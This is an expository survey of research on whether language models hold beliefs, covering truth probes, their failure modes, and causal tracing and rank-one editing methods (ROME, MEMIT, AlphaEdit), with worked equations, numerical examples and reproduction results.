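Levinstein and Herrmann use an example to show that an accurate probe needn't reveal what the model believes. Someone forecasts share prices very well by reversing every tip from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, yet they are the opposite of what he believes, and he keeps trading on his own opinions. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels by any means, and the model may use the same information differently or not at all.

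Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for calling an internal state a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The beliefs researchers decode should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about quantum computing. They chose accuracy over reasonableness because truth is much easier to check, even though a model trained on misleading text could reasonably hold a false belief.

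Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a sentence and its negation should get opposite scores. The method should also work on combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd.

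Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects. If a model stored truth along one line but reversed the direction for some topics, that would count as two decodings. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could track truth differently on different topics. Researchers would then have trouble reading its beliefs on a new topic.

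The last criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the representation to decide what to output, as one would rely on a belief. In one of their hypothetical examples, a user who is going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

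Probe scores can provide evidence for the first three criteria but not for use, which has to be tested by intervening on the model. Herrmann and Levinstein count Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment as evidence of use, but the experiment covers only labelling sentences as true or false, and a direction taken from merely likely text also had a large effect on that task. Testing use more widely is hard because the right outcome depends on what else the model is doing. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because the same correct information that makes an honest adviser more truthful also makes a dishonest one better at misleading.

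### Why consistency does not single out truth

Contrast-consistent search relies on consistency instead of labels, so it seemed to avoid the problem of labels. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA-30B with plain sentences and their negations. The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50–57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the researcher chooses which end of the direction to call "true" after seeing the results. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which the normalisation step is supposed to prevent.

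Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that such results are compatible with a perfect score on the method's own terms. Their first theorem concerns any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, however arbitrarily. Define a probe by

p(yes) = h

p(no) = 1 − h

This probe has a loss of zero, and its answer to every question is h.

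Suppose h is 1 if a question names a city and 0 if it doesn't. Then h is 0 for "Are cats mammals?" and 1 for "Is Paris in France?", even though the correct answer to both is "yes", so h doesn't measure truth.

| | Are cats mammals? | Is Paris in France? |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 1 |
| p(yes), p(no) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Consistency loss | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 |
| Confidence loss | (smaller of 0 and 1)² = 0 | (smaller of 1 and 0)² = 0 |
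| Probe's answer | no | yes |

The city detector gets one question right and one wrong, and reversing its direction only changes which one is wrong. A probe that tracked truth with slightly less than full confidence, giving 0.9 to the correct version and 0.2 to the other, would have a loss of 0.05, so it would do worse than the city detector by the method's own standard.

Real probes output values strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for them. Given any probe and any set of answers, they replace both of the probe's outputs with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the one in the set. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. This changes the answer but leaves the outputs exactly as consistent and confident as before. The proof requires a slightly corrected confidence loss, because the original rewards outputs near 0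 but not outputs near 1. Therefore, for any probe that tracks truth and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

The theorems don't show that contrast-consistent search actually finds such probes. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activation's components, so it may be unable to express most arbitrary rules. Which of the available features it learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the loss gives no reason to expect that feature to be truth. The theorems also don't apply to probes trained with labels, because one labeled question that the city detector gets wrong is enough to rule it out.

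### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised methods learn in practice, mainly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, followed once by a statement that its sentiment is "positive" and once by a statement that it is "negative". They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that do not use consistency: principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. All three methods were accurate on the ordinary prompts.

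Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Principal component analysis and k-means now mostly separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts. The results of contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting point, and many of the 50 runs distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

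Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a blatant distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and followed each review with her opinion of it, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the reviews. A plot of the activations showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, with positive and negative reviews forming smaller groups inside them. The model had represented the sentiment of the review, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

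Farquhar and colleagues caution that these results have a simpler explanation than the probes having found the beliefs of a simulated character. Each prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer, and a feature for whether the two words match would produce the same results.

A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. In the prompt's examples, she classifies texts by topic correctly, except that she refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the other two methods mostly gave the right one. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, were more robust. They stayed accurate in this experiment, and in the previous one they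 predicted Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times.

Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after contrast-consistent search to have the same problem. A model probably represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. More consistency tests therefore wouldn't necessarily rule them out.

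### Removing the distractions

Both versions of a contrast pair end in the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed", so it is surprising that a method that looks for differences between the versions detects which word was used. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of features, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends slightly on which word follows.

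For example, suppose that along some direction the "positive" and "negative" versions have values of 1.5 and −1.5 in Banana prompts but 0.5 and −0.5 in Shed prompts. The average is 1 for the positive versions and −1 for the negative ones. Contrast-consistent search subtracts these averages, which leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for Banana prompts and −0.5 and 0.5 for Shed prompts. The method rewards directions like this one, where the two versions have opposite values, even though the sign here depends on the random word.

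To fix this, Laurito and colleagues use cluster normalisation, which sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If Banana and Shed prompts are in different clusters, the subtraction leaves zero in both. They cluster the pairs by the average of the two activations in each pair. Every pair contains one true and one false version, so truth should largely cancel out of the average and survive the normalisation.

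On Mistral-7B with random words added to the prompt, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression trained with labels. Accuracy rose from 56% to 77% when the prompt included Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Few of the Mistral probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and they could not replicate the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried.

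Cluster normalisation made no difference when the prompt changed how the model approached the question. With or without clustering, a method based on principal component analysis was 66% accurate on a dataset of common claims with a plain prompt, and 79% with a prompt attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. Logistic regression, which uses labels, was 81% accurate with either prompt, so the relevant information was present in both cases and could be found using labels.

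### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

If a model answers correctly throughout a probe's training data, the labels match both the right answers and the model's outputs, so the probe might learn to predict either one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose outputs sometimes differ from the right answer.

They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. In another task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. They trained eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 such tasks separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

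Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and then applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answers. Both are scored against the truth. A share of 0 means that the probe is no better than one that repeats Bob's mistakes.

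The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. The results were similar when they created the quirk by retraining all of a model's weights instead of making their default small adjustment.

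This is good evidence against the claim that probes merely predict a model's output, but the result depends on the layer. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers instead of the right ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as it did at the best layer. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers for Bob.

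Results for unsupervised methods were mixed. Contrast-consistent search rarely followed Bob, which suggests it has some tendency to find features that don't depend on the character. But in the harder test, it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

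Bob is also just a name attached to one simple rule, whereas a model playing a conspiracy theorist has to represent a whole set of false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses that three models wrote while playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so recognising the character couldn't help tell them apart. The researchers recommend training probes on data in which truth doesn't correlate with other concepts.

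### Labels limited to what people know

With better data, researchers can separate truth from negation, random words and a character's opinion, because they know the right answers in those cases. They can't separate truth in the same way from what well-informed people would call true. In the quirky models, Bob's mistakes differ from both the truth and informed human opinion, so a probe for either would do equally well.

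Christiano and colleagues' point that mistaken labels favour a human simulator also applies to real datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts dataset labels the sentence that humans have five senses as true, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it isn't unambiguously true. If a model represented the sentence as false, a probe for what textbooks say would match the label and a truth probe wouldn't.

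Farquhar and colleagues see both a conceptual and a practical problem with labeling what a model knows. Researchers have no settled way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what they know or think it knows, so they can't be sure their labels describe the model. And if a model came to know things that no person knows, nobody could label them. Unsupervised methods avoid both problems but have trouble telling knowledge from other prominent features. Farquhar and colleagues leave open which of these problems is harder to solve.

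Herrmann and Levinstein note that a usable test set must also exclude disputed claims, such as those about free will, the economic effects of climate change by 2050, and whether most people benefit from multivitamins. They would like to know what a model believes about these questions.

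## The view that facts sit in identifiable places and can be rewritten

Researchers who probe for truth look for one signal that covers many statements, while those who edit facts usually study how a model recalls individual facts. Meng and colleagues claim that when a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it recalls the answer mainly in its middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject's name. They also claim that these layers store facts in a form simple enough to rewrite with one formula.

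### Causal tracing

The evidence for the location comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they record every activation and the probability of "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before these enter the first layer. The model can then no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. They measure how much this helps:

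indirect effect = P(answer with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer with noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which is expected because the model is about to answer there.

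An activation in the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which component produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention.

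They then restored an activation while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in a low layer now had no effect, while restoring one in a higher layer still worked. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead made no such difference. The information about the subject therefore has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it is useful for the answer.

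Meng and colleagues propose that each of these layers takes in a representation of the subject and outputs some of its properties. In their account, the outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. The place they identify is therefore a token and a range of layers, rather than a separate location for each fact.

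Some cases also differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the first word rather than the last triggers recall of the manufacturer, and something similar happens with "Mitsubishi Electric". The overall pattern does recur in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention matters more in both. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that even in a two-layer toy transformer, tracing gave the first MLP layer a higher score than the second.

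### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject's name to the answer. Their account of a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the activation at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
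3. Attention uses the relation to pick out "Apple" from what the model has recalled about the subject.

They tested this on about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. To find out when information reaches the last token, they prevented that token from attending to certain tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the subject had its largest effect in later layers, so information about the relation arrives first.

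Geva and colleagues examined what the model had recalled about a subject by converting the activation at the subject's last token directly into token probabilities and looking at the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

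For the last step, they applied the same conversion to what each layer adds at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top token was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before attention extracted it, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens at the subject, so attention was selecting one property, not just copying the most prominent one. But in nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer added such a vector, so the three steps are the usual route but not the only one. The conversion into tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers.

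They also found that in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. Part of the fact may therefore be stored outside the MLP layers, where an edit to an MLP matrix would leave it unchanged.

Other researchers look for smaller or larger units. Dai and colleagues claim to isolate "knowledge neurons", individual components inside MLP layers that are responsible for a fact, by calculating how sensitive the answer is to each one. Researchers studying "knowledge circuits" claim to isolate a connected set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the answer together, which is closer to what Geva and colleagues describe.

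### An MLP matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues call the input vector of an MLP layer's second matrix, W, a key and the output vector a value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value contains the information this layer retrieves about it.

One matrix can store many such pairs. Suppose the keys k₁, k₂ and so on all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then

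W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns v₁ for k₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and all the other products are 0. Real keys overlap, so a real matrix returns its values only approximately.

To edit a fact, the researcher needs a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v for the subject's key k. The simplest solution is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The added matrix is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the name rank-one model editing (ROME). For any other key x, the edit changes the output to

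W′x = Wx + (v − Wk)(kᵀx) / (kᵀk)

The spillover depends on how much x overlaps with k. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and the edit should make (1, 0) return (0, 1). Then v − Wk is (−1, 1). The stored key (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with (1, 0) by 0.8, so the edit changes its output from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1.4). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0), so it still returns (0, 1).

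ROME reduces this damage by taking the stored keys into account. Put all of them in a matrix K₀ and their values in V₀. Among all the matrices that return v for k, ROME chooses the one that fits the old pairs best:

minimise ‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² subject to W′k = v

Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ, which records how often keys point in each direction. If the original W was the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WC = V₀K₀ᵀ. With the new constraint, the method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term, so that W′C = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λkᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Solving for W′ and choosing Λ so that W′k = v gives

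W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If keys were spread evenly in all directions, this would be the same as the simple formula. Otherwise, it shifts the edit away from directions that many stored keys share. Suppose the stored keys in the example are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). They now return about (0.21, 1.19) and (0.35, 0.65). Compared with the simple formula, the first result is closer to its old value and the second is further away, but the total squared error falls from 1.28 to 0.94. Meng and colleagues can't list every key a model stores, so they estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

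### Writing a fact with ROME

Before applying the formula, ROME needs k and v. To find k, Meng and colleagues place the subject's name after 50 short random openings and average the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. To find v, they search for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city. The weights change only after this search, when the formula writes v into W.

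"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a dataset it introduces, built from false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The scores below cover 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. Each is the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one, except for locality, which is the percentage in which the new answer is less probable.

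| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures. Editing the "knowledge neurons" barely worked, which counts against the claim that they contain the fact. However, Dai and colleagues had developed their method on BERT, a different kind of model.

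Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing. They take this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store the facts. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues later found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing results don't predict where an edit will succeed.

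The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, an error it had made before the edit. Nothing in the edit implied the claim about the vaccine, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will generate plausible new claims without any basis.

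They also found that an edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a second edit. This makes sense if an MLP matrix is a memory indexed by subject, because a prompt about Seattle produces a different key from one about the Space Needle.

### Many facts and protected keys

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches of facts with a method called MEMIT. It puts all the new keys in a matrix K and their values in V, and looks for a change Δ to the weights that balances the new pairs against the old ones:

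minimise ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The solution is

Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the new keys to return exactly their new values. In the example with two stored keys, the key (1, 0) returns (0.32, 0.68), about two-thirds of the way from its old value to its new one.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because tracing had pointed to a range of them. For GPT-J, researchers usually edit layers 3 to 8. The first of these six layers makes a sixth of the change, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so no single matrix has to change very much.

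AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is stricter about old facts. It restricts Δ to directions that the stored keys don't use, an approach that researchers have also applied to ordinary fine-tuning. A projection matrix P removes the part of any vector that lies in the stored keys' directions, so PK₀ = 0. If every change has the form ΔP, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every stored key returns exactly the value it did before. For one new fact, leaving out some further terms, the edit is

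W′ = W + (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

Suppose we protect (0.8, 0.6) in the example. The only free direction is perpendicular to it, along (0.6, −0.8). Projecting k = (1, 0) onto that direction gives Pk = (0.36, −0.48), and kᵀPk is 0.36. The row vector in the edit is therefore (1, −1.33) instead of the simple formula's (1, 0). The edited matrix again maps (0.8, 0.6) to itself, so there is no spillover, but the update is 1.67 times as large.

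The update is about 1.67 (1/0.6) times as large as the simple edit because only part of the new key, with a length of 0.6, lies outside the protected direction. If the protected key had been about (0.98, 0.20), much closer to the new one, the update would have been five times as large as the simple edit. The update can also change the outputs for keys outside the protected set. The simple edit left the output for (0, 1) unchanged, but that key now returns (1.33, −0.33).

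| Method | New key (1, 0) | Stored key (0.8, 0.6) | Key (0, 1) | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Simple rank-one edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0.21, 1.19) | (0.35, 0.65) | 1.06 |
| MEMIT | (0.32, 0.68) | (0.40, 1.00) | (0.24, 0.76) | 0.72 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.33, −0.33) | 1.67 |

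The full version of AlphaEdit includes two penalties, one for disturbing earlier edits and one for making large updates. With Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits and λ for the strength of the second penalty, the update is

(V − WK)KᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that MEMIT approaches ROME as its objective puts ever more weight on the new facts, and approaches AlphaEdit as it puts ever more weight on the old ones.

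### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments with the published code, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On CounterFact, they closely matched the published efficacy, generalization and locality for all three original models. With Llama-3-8B, for example, efficacy was 99.3% (98.9% in the original paper), generalization was 93.4% (94.2%) and locality was 69.0% (67.9%). They describe ROME and MEMIT as having no explicit protection for old facts, which overlooks the K₀ terms above, but their experiments don't depend on that claim.

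Locality was 89.5% before editing, so AlphaEdit disturbed neighbouring facts in both the original results and the reproduction. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which covers a matrix's outputs only for a sample of stored keys. The keys of neighbouring subjects may lie partly outside the directions in that sample, like (0, 1) in the example.

Suresh and Hariharan couldn't reproduce the results for generated text. For Llama-3-8B, the text's score for consistency with the edited fact was 3.4, compared with a published 32.4. They traced part of the problem to a function in the code that can misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it improved the scores of the unedited models, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They couldn't determine whether the remaining problem was in the code or whether editing had damaged the models. If editing was the cause,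 the usual scores didn't detect serious damage, because they only compare the probabilities of two answers.

The method transferred to some newer models but not others. Efficacy reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 48.9% on Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2's extra normalisation after each MLP layer rescales the edit, which breaks the assumption that the layer's output is simply added to the residual stream. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already assigned the false answer a higher probability in 46.4% of cases. This is close to chance, so the test may not have measured the model's knowledge properly.

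Suresh and Hariharan also continued past the 3,000 edits of the original study. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models, about what guessing between two answers would give. After 10,000, it was still about 48% on two models but had risen to 69.4% on Llama-3-8B and 97.8% on GPT-J. It would be strange for further editing to repair a ruined model, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or comes from the evaluation. The damage to Llama-3-8B's general abilities is clearer, since its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

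### Why repeated edits add up

Earlier methods fail sooner. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. The edits increasingly changed unrelated facts, and then the model abruptly forgot a great deal at the same points where the edited weights jumped away from their original values. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on Llama-3-8B over 5,000 edits, made in batches of 100. Most collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest.

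Whether edits are made one at a time or in batches seems to matter as much as how many there are. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that on the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, but MEMIT still worked when it made 10,000 edits in a single batch. Suresh and Hariharan made their 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so they changed the weights only 20 times, which may explain why AlphaEdit did so much better in their study.

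Liu, Liu and colleagues explain these failures by calculating how far the weights can move after t edits. When a method ignores earlier edits, as MEMIT does, updates need not shrink, so the total can grow in proportion to t. AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing earlier edits grows as they accumulate, so the limit on each new update shrinks roughly as 1/t. The total can then grow only as fast as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about log t. After 10,000 edits, this sum is about 9.8.

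To stop the growth altogether, they designed a sequential method that gives the same result as editing all the facts in one batch. It measures every new fact against the original weights W₀ and keeps two running sums:

A = λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ) + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ), where rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on new and old facts. The total change after t edits is BA⁻¹. Each new edit adds one term to each of the sums A and B, and the method then recalculates the total change, which also adjusts the earlier edits. Both sums grow in proportion to t, so their ratio stays within a fixed limit.

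These limits assume that keys and required changes stay below a certain size, an assumption that fails once a model begins to collapse. The equivalence to batch editing is also exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another's targets, and in MEMIT they do. Even so, the version of MEMIT based on this method held up well on Qwen3-8B. As the number of CounterFact edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

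Other scores from the same experiment were much worse. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts, and locality was 8.8%. Most of the shortfall was already present after 1,000 edits, when the figures were 54.4% and 11.3%. Liu, Liu and colleagues count a success only when the new answer is the most probable of all possible outputs, which is stricter than comparing two answers. By that standard, their method prevents collapse much better than it changes a single fact cleanly.

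### The same place in a different kind of model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that write from left to right, in which only the last token of a name can reflect the whole name. The location that tracing identifies could be a consequence of that design. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and in which each token can attend to those on both sides.

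Park and Jo compared the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively. The models in each pair have about the same size and number of layers. Causal tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token in all four models. The LLaDA result is more informative because its developers trained LLaDA from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the pattern. Recall seems less concentrated in one place in the diffusion models, because the effect was weaker and more spread out in them, even for facts on which both models in a pair were equally confident.

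With small adjustments, MEMIT worked on these models too. Edits worked best at the last subject token, but they also worked well at the first. The most effective layers overlapped with those tracing had identified but did not match them exactly.

However, the results deteriorated quickly when the new answer was several tokens long. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model predict both words while both are hidden. But when the model writes its answer, it may fill in one word first and then predict the other with the first already visible, which the search did not cover. Park and Jo added such partly completed answers to the search, which restored much of the lost performance. The original edit was in the right place, but the value it stored worked only when the whole answer was hidden.

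## The view that an edit changes the answer and leaves the knowledge

Critics of locate-then-edit methods accept that ROME and its successors change a model's answers, but they doubt that an edit replaces the old fact. The edit may only add a stronger signal for the new answer while the signal for the old one remains.

Suppose three layers each add 1 to the score for "Paris" when a model reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and an edit makes a fourth layer add 4 to the score for "Rome". Rome now wins by 4 to 3, so the edit passes its efficacy test. The other three layers still add 3 to the score for Paris, and a prompt that added another 2 would restore the old answer.

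### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

If edits replaced stored facts, they should work best in the layers that store them. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* makes the comparison fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At each of nine layers, Hase, Bansal and colleagues measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then edited the fact at the same layer with ROME and scored the result:

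edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer, so an edit that raises it from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing linked most strongly to that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

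Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

That comparison is a little unfair to tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to explain. The other experiments are a better test because they covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when the edit had to produce the correct answer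 despite noise in the subject's name, which is also the setup used in tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers, as in the example with Paris and Rome. Tracing finds where information about the answer travels through the model, while editing finds where a change is enough to alter the answer. Many layers could store a fact even if only some do, but this is still a hypothesis, and a slightly odd one, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and researchers can't freely swap layers.

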